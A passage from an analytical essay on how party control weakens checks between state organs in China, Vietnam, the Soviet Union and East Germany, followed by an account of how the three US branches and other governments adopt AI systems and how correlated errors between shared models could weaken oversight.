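But the missing woman's family kept demanding an execution, and more than 200 villagers signed a petition. In October 1997 the political-legal committee of Jingmen, the city that governed the county, called a meeting of judges and prosecutors. It decided that county prosecutors would try the case in the county court and that She would go to prison. A county court can't impose a life or death sentence, and its appeals go to the city court, so the case would not return to the High Court. The county court sentenced She to 15 years in June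 1998, and the city court upheld the sentence that September. The missing woman, who was She's wife, came home alive in 2005.

The committee could not legally convict anyone, so it needed the courts to issue the judgment. In the usual procedure, according to Li, the committee summons the officials handling the case to report on it. The outcome is agreed at a meeting, and the committee sends it to each institution in a memo without legal reasoning. In some Hubei cases about unlicensed tobacco sales, the instruction was to imprison every defendant without probation. Courts may not cite the instruction, so the judgment shows only a court applying the law to the evidence.

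She Xianglin's conviction was one of several wrongful murder convictions that turned the public against these committees. In 2013 the central commission told the committees not to coordinate cases with unclear facts or weak evidence, and not to give specific opinions on guilt "in normal circumstances". That exception could cover the cases the party cares about most. Li also points out that no rule lets a court refuse an unwarranted instruction from a superior party leader.

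### Changes from 2018 to 2026

The Chinese Communist Party has taken more direct control of the state since 2018. That year it absorbed several government offices and turned four informal groups, including those for foreign affairs and the economy, into official party commissions. It also had the National People's Congress create the National Supervisory Commission, which took over corruption investigations from the procuratorates. Party inspectors could previously investigate only party members, but together with the new commission they can investigate any public employee.

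In 2023 the party created a department whose duties include directing the government office for citizens' complaints. Asia Society suggests that this gives Xi more direct control over information about public discontent. In March 2024 the National People's Congress revised the law governing the State Council, China's cabinet, by 2,883 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions. Article 3 now requires the cabinet to carry out the decisions of the party's Central Committee. The main drafters were the State Council's general office and the justice ministry, both under the cabinet, according to NPC Observer's *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China*.

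Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that the division of work between party and government had ended after four decades (*'Two sessions' 2024*). Changhao (2024), in *NPC 2024*, considered the clause more symbolic than practical because the party already dominated the cabinet. These views are compatible because the division of work had already been shrinking for years when the law confirmed the change.

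In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for the party's commissions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) presents them as a way to strengthen central leadership over major tasks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* suggests that Xi may be tightening control or, conversely, that other leaders may be trying to bind him to formal procedures. Courts can't examine the party's activities, so the party has to police itself, and in October 2026 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", as reported in Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes* (2026).

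### The case for unified leadership, and its critics

Chinese officials hold that the party's leadership is compatible with the law. In *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, Wan (2026), who directs the congress's library, describes lawmaking as a single process that turns "the Party's propositions and the people's will" into law. A senior prosecutor quoted by Li described the party as in the law, under it and above it at the same time.

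Officials also defend party coordination on practical grounds. Peng Zhen, an early head of the party's legal work, asked how so many cases could get done if police, prosecutors and courts each did their part without meeting. A party that can give orders to all of them can end a deadlock quickly, and the courts themselves have asked for such help. But the party created part of the problem. Its ranking system denies courts authority over powerful agencies, so they need the party's support to enforce judgments against them.

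The third argument comes from history. When the NPC amended China's constitution in 2018, *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, blamed the Soviet collapse on the decision to remove the Communist Party's guaranteed role from Article 6 of the Soviet constitution. Chinese leaders also had their own experience from the 1980s, when the party handed more decisions to state bodies and began removing party groups from ministries. After the protests of 1989 threatened its rule, it brought the groups back.

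Zhao Ziyang, who led that reform, had not wanted to weaken the party. According to Li, he argued that a party free of daily administration could supervise state organs more objectively and settle disputes between them. Zhao had identified a real problem with unified leadership. When a party committee helps convict someone, it has its own reputation to protect if somebody later questions the evidence, and no other body has the authority to correct it.

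Critics outside the party put more weight on the lack of limits. Li argues that in China, the party doesn't have to define in advance which matters are political. It can leave courts alone for years and still claim any case at any time, so courts are free to decide ordinary disputes only as long as the party allows it.

### What the instruments do to the three conditions

These instruments all leave an organ's legal powers formally in place, although the low rank of courts makes some of their powers hard to use. The instruments mainly affect whether officials want to use their powers and whether they decide for themselves when to.

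| Instrument | Motive to check | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-role clause | Weakened, since resisting the party now looks unlawful | Mostly unaffected |
| Nomenklatura | Largely removed, since the party controls promotion | Narrowed by the choice of people |
| Party groups | Removed once the group has decided | Replaced by the group's decision on major matters |
| Double posts | Largely removed, since leaders would be checking their own policies | Narrowed, since the same few people decide for several organs |
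| Party departments and commissions | Weakened | Replaced where they decide first |
| Prior approval of bills | Weakened | Replaced on the points the leadership settles |
| Party discipline | Removed by fear of punishment | Mostly unaffected |

The party can also give one state organ a reason to check another. The German research institute MERICS (2020) found that from 2015 the NPC Standing Committee frequently vetoed government bills, and that the party leadership encouraged this stronger role. Open defeats of bills are extremely rare, so most of this resistance must have happened before a final vote. The legislature did check the cabinet, but the party could decide when it did so.

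Party control shapes officials' judgment less completely than their actions. The High Court judges in She's case recognized that the evidence was weak, and the committee got its conviction by keeping the case away from them. Beijing Review's *Chinese Legislature Urged to Uphold CPC's Leadership* reports that in 2016 Zhang Dejiang, then head of the NPC, urged legislators to "think and act in line with" the Central Committee. The party can control how legislators act much more easily than how they think.

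## How complete was party control, and what happened to the organs when it weakened?

Party leaders can decide only a limited number of questions themselves. Even in China, where the party chose the head of every ministry and province, those heads spent much of their time bargaining with one another and sometimes blocked what their superiors wanted.

In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published a study of how China planned its large energy projects. Brødsgaard credits it with the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism", a system in which one party rules but many offices share the authority to get anything done. Authority is shared partly because a ministry and a province have equal rank, so a project that needs both has to offer something to each. Mertha (2009) explains in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that agencies and regions work their own goals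 into a policy while they carry it out. For example, in 1984 the government settled on a water level of 150 meters for the reservoir behind the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. Chongqing, a large city upstream, wanted 180 meters so that big ships could reach its harbor, and the planners eventually chose 175.

Mertha found that by the 2000s, people with no formal part in a decision had learned to use these divisions. Officials in an earthquake bureau could criticize a dam's geology without fear of reprisal, because geology was their job. When planners proposed a dam at Yangliuhu, close to an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old, supporters presented it as economic development for China's poor west, while opponents called it a threat to the nation's heritage. The heritage argument gave the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, a legitimate reason to intervene.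 The province dropped the dam in 2003.

Some offices therefore had the power, motive and independent judgment to stop others, but they were defending their own territory and could do so only on some subjects. Lieberthal's *The "Fragmented Authoritarianism" Model and Its Limitations* (1992) places the fragmentation below the very top of the system, and most of the research behind the model concerned economic projects. Mertha saw very little deviation from the official line on Taiwan or Tibet. Scholars disagree about how well the model fits China under Xi, according to a 2021 essay for the Japan Forum on International Relations.

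### Recorded votes against official proposals

Disagreements of this kind occasionally reached a legislature. On April 3, 1992, the National People's Congress approved the Three Gorges dam by 1,767 votes to 177, with 664 abstentions and 25 delegates not voting, according to Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam*. A third of those present withheld their support, despite what Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* calls strenuous official attempts to muzzle the debate.

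The delegates had reasons to doubt the project. Shi and Ji (1994), in *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)*, describe a 1986 report by a committee of the state's own advisory assembly. After investigating the site for 38 days, the committee's members concluded that the dam would cost three times the official estimate and would not solve the flooding problem. But many delegates had little information about the project. One complaint about the vote became the title of Three Gorges Probe's *'No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness'* (2002).

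It was also unusual for the delegates to vote on a dam at all. Cho (2003) reports in *Public Supervisors and Reflectors* that China's plan for 1986–90 included 57 infrastructure projects costing more than a billion yuan each, and that the government submitted none of them to the congress. The delegates could withhold their support for the dam because the government had decided to put it to a vote, which Cho attributes to strong demands from some delegates and to the government's wish to lighten its own burden.

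The table shows some of the congress's best-known divided votes, with a later one for comparison. The last column counts votes against and abstentions, plus the 25 delegates who did not vote in 1992.

| Year | Question before the National People's Congress | Share withholding support |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Three Gorges dam | 33% |
| 1993 | Promotion of Li Tieying, a Politburo member, to the State Council | 30% |
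| 1997 | Annual report of the chief prosecutor | More than 40% |
| 2001 | Annual report of the Supreme People's Court | 26% |
| 2017 | Annual report of the chief prosecutor | 8% |

All of these proposals passed. Li Tieying, the only nominee for his post, won it with 2,037 votes (Los Angeles Times, *722 in China's Docile Congress Break Ranks*, 1993). In *Loyale Ambitionen*, Holbig (2001) found that dissent stayed within a fairly narrow range from year to year and was always highest on matters connected with corruption. The party itself had denounced corruption for decades, so a delegate who voted against a prosecutor's report was hardly defying the party. Holbig concluded that the congress was growing more ambitious toward the government and the courts while remaining loyal to the party.

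It is also unclear how safe delegates felt when they voted. The Irish Times' *Chinese parliament sends signal to party* reports that secret voting let them send signals to the party, but The Independent's *Congress protests at China's rising crime* reports a widespread assumption that the government could see how each delegate voted. Dissent has shrunk since then. Caixin Global's *High Work Report Approval Rating Should Not Derail Push for Judicial Reform* (2017) reports 180 votes against the chief prosecutor's report that year, with 46 abstentions. The 2024 law that bound the cabinet to the party's decisions passed almost unanimously.

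Local congresses have gone further. On February 14, 2001, the congress of Shenyang, a large city in the northeast, rejected the annual report of the city's main court. CCTV's *China's NPC tightening supervisory powers* called this the first such rejection in China, though Cho found that a county congress in Qinghai province had done the same in April 2000. Party leaders had approved the Shenyang report beforehand, and they normally hold a meeting before such votes to tell deputies who are party members how to vote. No law specified who was responsible after a rejection or what the penalty was, so nobody knew what should happen next. The congress passed a new version by a wide majority that August.

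The Shenyang deputies faced a weakened opponent. The city's mayor had resigned a few months earlier and later went on trial for corruption (China Daily, *Former mayor of Shenyang goes on trial for bribery*, 2001). That October the party expelled the court's former president for taking bribes (China Daily, *Ten corrupt senior officials dismissed from CPC*, 2001). The deputies may well have been angry themselves, but they had seen that Beijing no longer protected the city's leaders.

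Cho's *From "Rubber Stamps" to "Iron Stamps"* (2002) argues that local congresses depend on such protection themselves. In a 1994 survey of 61 congresses, only 28% of the chairs were also secretaries or deputy secretaries of the local party committee, while every local head of government held such a post. People said that legislatures supervise governments in the state, but governments supervise legislatures in the party. The congresses grew bolder in the 1990s after the party's leaders decided that they could help control corrupt local officials, but their success was limited. In Anhui province, officials corrected only about 30% of the problems that congresses identified.

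### A legislature that defeated a government project

Vietnam's National Assembly has rejected a major government project, which China's congress has never done. On June 19, 2010, it refused to approve a high-speed railway between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City that would have cost $56 billion, about half of the country's annual output. Neither of the two proposed versions won half the votes, according to Báo Bình Dương's *National Assembly rejects express railway project* (2010). The Hanoist's *Vietnam's gravy train derailed* (2010) gives the result as 178 to 157, which fits a deputy's remark in *Vietnam legislature rejects bullet train in rare move* that the majority against was between 20 and 30. Ben Kerkvliet, a Vietnam specialist quoted in Viet Tan's *Vietnam legislature evolving, but still communist* (2010), knew of no earlier case of the assembly rejecting a prominent government project.

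Within weeks of the refusal, the government was studying shorter lines. In November 2024 it brought back the full railway, now priced at $67.3 billion, and the assembly approved it with 92.48% in favor, according to Vietnam Hoi Nhap's *US$67.3 billion high speed railway project sails through National Assembly*. The economy had grown so much that the cost had fallen to roughly a seventh of annual output. The assembly's refusal was therefore an effective check on spending, because it delayed the project by fourteen years, until the main objection to it was much weaker.

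The Hanoist, however, interpreted the vote as a sign of a split in the leadership, not of a more independent assembly. Ben Noble, who studies Russia's parliament, makes a general version of this argument in *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020), which asks why parliaments in undemocratic countries sometimes rewrite the executive's bills. Noble proposes that ministries often fail to settle a dispute in the cabinet and continue it in parliament, as an alternative to the explanation that legislators have gained influence. For example, a finance ministry that dislikes a bill the energy ministry has already pushed through the cabinet can ask friendly legislators to amend it. Noble adds that parliamentary stages help rival factions in the executive learn what the others are doing and check whether they keep their agreements.

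The argument may not fully carry over from modern Russia, which is not a party-state, but it fits the communist cases quite well. China's leaders had disagreed about the Three Gorges dam for decades. Vietnam's prime minister faced rivals in the party, and when nearly a third of the assembly expressed dissatisfaction with him in 2013, some citizens saw that as infighting too, according to Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam's Prime Minister Slammed in Rare Confidence Vote* (2013). None of these votes shows that a legislature can check the leadership itself, because in none of them did the legislature defeat something that a united leadership wanted.

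A check that works only when the leaders are divided still has some value. It resembles the factions in an American ruling party, which can defeat a bill but seldom start an investigation. But it fails when the leaders all agree on something that is wrong.

### One false harvest from many sources

China's leaders made a mistake of this kind during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao began in 1958 to industrialize within a few years and merge the country's farms into huge communes. Communes competed to report record crops. In September 1958, *People's Daily* printed a claim from Huanjiang county, in the southern region of Guangxi, of a rice yield equivalent to nearly 1,000 tonnes per hectare. A normal field produced less than three tonnes per hectare, but local officials had moved ripe plants from many fields into one. By the end of the year, the government was announcing a national grain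 harvest of 375 million tonnes, compared with about 195 million in 1957. Chinese statisticians later put the true 1958 figure at 200 million.

Everyone who might have corrected the harvest figure had a reason to confirm it. A county secretary who reported his harvest honestly looked lazy or disloyal beside a neighbor who reported triple. Provincial leaders wanted to impress Beijing, and newspapers took orders from the party's propaganda officials. Local statistical offices worked under the party committees whose success they were supposed to measure. A leader in Beijing could have found that the press, the provincial reports and the official statistics agreed, but their agreement would have been no evidence that they were right. These incentives made it almost inevitable that different reviewers would all make the same mistake at once, which Hamilton thought would seldom happen.

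The state based its grain collections on the harvests officials had claimed. In 1957 it took about 25% of the crop. In 1959 it took about 40% of a crop that had shrunk to 170 million tonnes, and exported more than four million tonnes. The harvest fell again in 1960, to about 144 million tonnes. Estimates of deaths from the resulting famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

Evidence of a shortage reached the leaders, but they misread some of it. When collectors could not find the grain that villages had reported, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it. In January 1959 Zhao Ziyang, a party secretary in Guangdong who later tried to separate the party from the state, reported large hidden stocks in one county. Mao circulated the report with approval, and searches for hidden grain spread. That summer the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap Forward in a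 private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him, and the party then punished some three million members and officials as "right opportunists", after which few people risked repeating the warning.

Scholars disagree about how much of the famine to attribute to false reports. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) estimated that moving workers and resources from farms into industry caused about a third of the fall in grain output, and that taking too much grain from farmers, which left them too hungry to work properly, caused more than a quarter. They attributed a smaller share to bad weather, which the government had long blamed. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) studied distribution and found that in the famine years, unlike other years, more people died in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that the state fixed each region's quota from past harvests and could not adjust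 it when the crop failed, so productive regions lost the most. On this account, rigid planning could have killed many people even if every official had been honest.

James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) linked excess deaths more directly to party careers. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternates, who had more to gain from promotion. Provinces led by alternates handed over more grain, and Kung and Chen estimated that the leaders' rank accounted for about a sixth of the excess death rate.

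Some historians, including Frank Dikötter, argue that Mao knew enough by 1959 to stop and chose not to. Ignorance is a better explanation for the decisions of 1958 than for those made after Peng's letter. Either way, no state organ outside the leadership forced a correction. The National People's Congress, which legally supervised the cabinet, met in the spring of 1960 without challenging the policy and did not meet at all in 1961. Officials in the villages could still judge for themselves that people were starving, but they had a strong motive not to say so, which left the officials above them with much less to base their own judgment on.

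### How the Soviet legislature came back to life

Dormant powers are powers an organ holds in law but does not use. Soviet voters, for example, could legally cross out the single name on the ballot at every election, and a candidate who did not win more than half the votes would lose. Hardly anyone crossed out the name, partly because a voter who entered the booth to mark the ballot was conspicuous.

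Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's leader from 1985, wanted a stronger legislature to help him against officials who were resisting his reforms. In December 1988 the old Supreme Soviet, which met for a few days a year and voted unanimously, amended the constitution to create a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 members. Organizations such as the party and the trade unions filled 750 seats, and voters filled the rest in March 1989. About three-quarters of the districts had more than one candidate. In Leningrad, the regional party chief, Yuri Solovyov, ran unopposed but lost because most voters crossed out his name.

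About 87% of the new deputies were party members, up from 71% in the Supreme Soviet elected in 1984, but many of these members had won by opposing local party bosses and had to think about their voters as well as their superiors. The first session, in May and June 1989, ran live on television for two weeks, and so many people watched at work that industrial output reportedly fell. Deputies criticized the KGB and the war in Afghanistan. The smaller Supreme Soviet that the congress chose from its own members rejected several of the prime minister's nominees for the cabinet. A commission of deputies investigated how troops had killed about 20 demonstrators in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, and blamed military and party leaders.

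The party's leading role was still in Article 6 of the constitution. In December 1989 the physicist and former dissident Andrei Sakharov and his allies tried to put the article on the agenda and lost by 1,138 votes to 839. After large demonstrations in Moscow, the party's Central Committee gave way in February 1990, and on March 14 the congress amended the article to allow other parties to compete. It created a presidency at the same session and elected Gorbachev to it the next day. He hoped the new office would replace the party as the body that held the state together.

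### The republics use their paper sovereignty

The Soviet Union was a federation of 15 republics, and its 1977 constitution called each a sovereign state with the right "freely to secede". As long as the party chose the leaders of every republic, that right had no practical effect. Yet each republic except Russia had its own party organization, and all of them had assemblies, ministries and borders.

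Estonia's legislature declared in November 1988 that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, soon after its first competitive republican elections. On June 12 of that year, Russia's new congress, chaired by Boris Yeltsin, declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13. Officials and factory managers then received contradictory laws from two governments and had to decide which to obey. Republics began to keep taxes they had once sent to Moscow. After hard-liners failed to seize power in August 1991, Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

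In *Subversive Institutions* (1999), the political scientist Valerie Bunce traces this outcome to the national republics that communist rulers had created to make a multinational state easier to govern. The republics gave each nation a territory, a set of offices and a class of politicians with experience in running them. When the party weakened, those politicians could turn an existing government into an independent one. Her best evidence is that all three of Europe's communist federations, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, broke up along the borders of their republics, while Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania, which had no such republics, stayed whole.

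Eight countries are a small sample, and the federations had more national divisions to begin with, which is why they were federations. But Bunce's argument explains the timing and borders well. Many peoples in the Soviet Union had grievances, and those with a full republic in 1991 usually got a state, while those with a lower-ranking territory, such as the Chechens, did not.

### The Volkskammer before and after its first free election

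East Germany's parliament, the Volkskammer, had recorded only one divided vote in nearly forty years. In 1972, 14 members voted against a law allowing abortion and 8 abstained. In the 1986 election, voters approved a single list of candidates that gave the ruling Socialist Unity Party and its allies every seat.

Most of those members still held their seats on November 13, 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened. They chose a new president of the parliament by secret ballot and questioned ministers in front of television cameras. The finance minister revealed that the state owed 130 billion marks, which many of the members who had approved its budgets apparently hadn't known. On December 1 they removed the party's leading role from the constitution, with no votes against and five abstentions.

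Once the ruling party could no longer punish them, the Volkskammer's members used powers they had held all along, like the eleven Mexican justices whom the PRI had chosen. But the Mexican court ruled repeatedly against the PRI while it still held the presidency, whereas the Volkskammer acted only after huge street protests and the fall of the party leader, Erich Honecker. The Volkskammer mostly reacted to events, and its members had lost too much credibility to govern.

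East Germans elected a new parliament, the Volkskammer, on March 18, 1990, with a turnout of 93%. Few of its 400 members had ever sat in a parliament, yet they passed 164 laws in about six months. On August 23 they voted by 294 to 62 to join West Germany, and on October 3 both the East German state and its parliament ceased to exist.

### Revival without a balance

These histories give some support to keeping legal powers that nobody uses. Reformers in Moscow, Vilnius and East Berlin did not have to create a parliament or argue about who was entitled to call one. They also had people who could run it. Anatoly Sobchak, who led the Tbilisi inquiry, was a law professor. Ministries had trained staff, and republican governments already knew how to collect taxes. If the party had abolished the assemblies and governed through its own committees, its opponents would have had to build all of this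 during a crisis.

However, the Soviet assemblies needed Gorbachev's help to revive their powers. He introduced competitive elections and chose not to use enough force to reverse the results. Chinese leaders faced mass protests in the same year and sent in the army. The two countries' assemblies had held rather similar powers on paper, so the powers alone can't explain why only the Soviet assemblies began to use them.

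A more serious objection is that revival in the Soviet Union destroyed the state instead of restoring a balance between its organs. Steven Solnick's *Stealing the State* (1998) compares the collapse to a bank run. Once officials saw that their superiors could no longer punish disobedience, they rushed to take the money and property within reach before others did. Many of the people who used dormant powers in 1990 and 1991 were protecting their own positions in this way, and checked the central government at most as a side effect.

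Soviet law also offered little balance between branches to restore. Its principle of unity of power caused no trouble while the party told the assembly what to do, but without the party, the assembly had a legal claim to decide everything. Russia inherited this arrangement and added an elected president. Moore's *The Path to the New Russian Constitution* describes years of bitter negotiation over how to divide power between the president and the assembly, which ended in violence. On September 21, 1993, Yeltsin dissolved the legislature, although the constitution gave him no power to do so, and the Constitutional Court ruled against him. On October 4, his tanks fired on the parliament building. The official death toll for the conflict was 147.

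Each side in Moscow met all three conditions of a working check, but the two sides had no agreed limit to their powers and no referee whom both would obey. The constitution Russians approved that December gave most of the power to the president. The Kathmandu Post's *Putin's constitutional autocracy* (2020) argues that this did not make later authoritarian rule inevitable, but it left the legislature with far less power to resist. Mexico's Supreme Court, by contrast, recovered under a constitution that already divided power among the branches, and the president obeyed the court's orders.

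## Do the branches already share AI systems, and does sharing make them agree?

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the US government, announced that all three branches could buy access to Anthropic's AI model Claude for one dollar. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) described the offer as a one-year package. GSA doesn't choose software for Congress or the courts, so it made the offer to them "pending their approval".

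Later evidence suggests that the offer did not bring Claude into general use in all three branches. The House of Representatives permits Claude, but its offices seem to have bought ordinary subscriptions. Gizmodo reports that CNBC found 37 House payments for Claude over twelve months, totaling $13,160, or about $356 each. The Senate has not approved Claude, according to a piece published by AEI, a Washington think tank. Of the 112 federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025, only one had ever used Claude in judicial work.

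Claude was used most widely in the executive branch. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists two national laboratories, a NASA center and a trial at the government's personnel office. In February 2026, GSA removed Claude from its purchasing system after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, and an official said the dollar deal was over. GSA put Claude back a month later because a federal court had paused the order. GSA did not mention the dollar deal in its statement.

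The fact that every branch has been offered an AI system, or even permits its use, is therefore weak evidence that the branches share it. Measurements of actual use are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

### What Congress does with chatbots

In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work with Senate data. The one-page notice gives every Senate employee Copilot and a free license for one of the other two (404 Media, *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*). The Senate had allowed chatbots since 2023, but only for research or with non-sensitive data (FedScoop, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*). House staff may use the same three products and Claude (The New York Times, *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*). McDaniel (2026),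 in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that in September Senate offices still lacked authorization for any of the more advanced AI tools.

The best account of actual use is The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (August 2026), based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. They use chatbots to write speeches and press releases, sort constituent mail and draft amendments. One office pasted a chatbot's reply into the public record of a defense bill, including its time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A group of House Republicans has built its own tool, the "Byrd Bot", to write budget provisions that comply with a Senate rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

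Staff also use AI in oversight. One subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write members' questions for them. An agency can use a similar system to prepare its witness. If both systems fail to identify the same weakness in the agency's program, the committee may not ask about it and the witness may not expect the question. The Post's reporting doesn't show that this has happened.

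People familiar with the House's decisions told the Post that Congress adopted AI quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch, which it could not otherwise oversee effectively. That motive is reasonable, but it also gives Congress a reason to buy the same kind of tool as the agency it oversees.

Congress's rules on AI are loose, and nobody seems to enforce them. The House forbids staff from letting AI finalize legislation or giving chatbots constituents' personal information, but most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and no one could name a person either chamber had disciplined. Settings built into the software are harder to ignore. The House's version of Copilot is set not to criticize parties or politicians, which limits every office that uses it.

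House records show that the House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and the Post reports that roughly half are in use. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey by Penta Group, a consultancy, of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten said they used AI at least daily. The share who said it informed their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%. The published figures combine the branches, and self-reports are only a rough guide to what influences people.

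### Judges use it less, and use different products

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common tool was the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38% had used at least once. ChatGPT was second at 29%, and nobody used it daily.

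Legal research was the main use. Five of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and only six appeals judges replied. Judges also may not know all the ways their staff use AI. One reported that a law clerk had asked an AI tool for a memo as an experiment, and that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

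The courts also lack a common policy. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, in its interim guidance, it warns users against delegating decisions to AI and tells them to verify the AI's output. Individual courts approve their own tools. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 districts in effect have 94 independent technology departments. This lack of coordination is inconvenient for judges, but it makes it less likely that one AI system will come to advise the whole judiciary.

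State courts can be more centralized. New Jersey's court system built an internal AI tool that had 11 users in early 2025 and now has more than 2,000. The tool runs on a publicly available model inside the courts' own network, so the courts control the data but did not create the model.

| Part of the US government | What it permits | What is known about use |
|---|---|---|
| House | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude | About half of 6,000 Copilot licenses in use; ChatGPT dominates identifiable spending |
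| Senate | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT | Interviews, but no public count of users |
| Executive agencies | Varies by agency | Contracts and product launches, but no usage figures comparable with the House's |
| Federal courts | Varies by court and judge | 62% of responding judges had used AI, 22% at least weekly |

### How few suppliers there are

House offices spent $113,740 on ChatGPT and Claude in the year to March 2026, and 88% of it went to ChatGPT. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026), which uses CNBC's figures, reports this as a share of all visible AI spending. POPVOX, a company that makes tools for following Congress, counted more kinds of AI software over fifteen months and found that 72% of the $156,693 spent went to OpenAI. Both counts miss free accounts, the Senate and Copilot, which the House buys centrally. They show which subscriptions individual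 House offices chose, but little about how much work each system does.

Products with different names can also run on the same company's models. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, although it has added others. CoCounsel, a legal assistant that a fifth of the surveyed judges had used, was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 when it launched in 2023. A House aide with Copilot, an agency lawyer with ChatGPT and a judge with a legal research service may therefore all be using one company's models. They may also be using different versions of those models, with different instructions and documents, and suppliers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to tell.

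Outside government, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received about 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models, according to a late 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. The market changes quickly, but few people dispute that a handful of companies supply most of it.

The executive branch buys from the same companies. The health department gave its employees ChatGPT in September 2025, and that December the Pentagon opened a platform for about three million people, with Gemini as the first model. Brookings counts 1,319 Defense Department AI contracts in 2026, against 134 at the health department, but these counts don't show which models officials consult. Congress has trouble finding this out too. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on President Trump's use of AI to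 inform military operations, including which records the administration keeps (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

OpenAI has the clearest presence of any company in all three branches, though its presence in the courts is limited. Congress may also get its own system. The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million in 2026 for an AI platform for its research arm, which briefs lawmakers of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026). Its acting head also told senators that the Library was willing to lead work on a platform for all of Congress, according to FedScoop.

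### Governments that plan to share

China's leaders encourage shared AI, at least within the administration. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning commission issued guidelines for using large models in government work. The two agencies told county governments that they should generally reuse models and computing power from higher levels of government instead of building their own. They also limited the models to a supporting role.

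China's courts have gone further than American ones. The Supreme People's Court released a legal model called Faxin in November 2024 as a base for AI tools in courts across the country. Shenzhen's main court had launched its own system that June, covering 85 steps from filing a case to drafting the judgment. In the same city, the Futian district government introduced 70 "digital employees" in February 2025, all running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some local courts have also adopted DeepSeek, and Chinese media reported that delegates to the National People's Congress used it to prepare proposals in March 2025.

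In these examples, governments, courts and congresses all use DeepSeek, but the examples don't establish that the three bodies in any one city use the same installation. In its December 2022 opinion, the top court said that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and that its output is for reference only. Judges may not treat the output that way in practice, particularly when a court's managers measure how fast they work.

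The United Arab Emirates has the most explicit plan to connect lawmaking, administration and courts. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that would link every federal and local law with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments, and officials expected it to make drafting up to 70% faster. Two months later Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026.

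The Emirati plan would make court rulings an input to the system that proposes new laws, so a misreading of those rulings could pass into legislation. But announcements can't show how often ministers follow the system's advice. The country has an appointed government and a largely advisory legislature, so it has fewer checks for a shared system to weaken.

### How to measure shared mistakes

Two accurate advisers will usually agree because both are right, so researchers have to check cases where the first is wrong to find out whether the second adds protection.

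Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes were independent, the second would miss 20% of the 20 questions the first missed, so both would miss only 4. Suppose instead that both miss 12.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Correlated mistakes | 72 | 16 | 12 |

Errors are correlated when different judges or models make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If two models' errors become correlated, the second may catch only 8 of the first one's 20 mistakes instead of 16, even though each model is as accurate as before.

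It also matters whether the models choose the same wrong answer, because if they disagree, a reader at least knows that something needs checking. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that both picked a wrong one at random would match a third of the time. If they match on 9 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, the rate is 75%.

A single score can combine these facts. The models in the example give the same answer on 81 questions, the 72 that both get right and the 9 with matching mistakes. By chance, two models this accurate would agree on about 65, which is 64 plus a third of 4. The score is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

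(0.81 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.45

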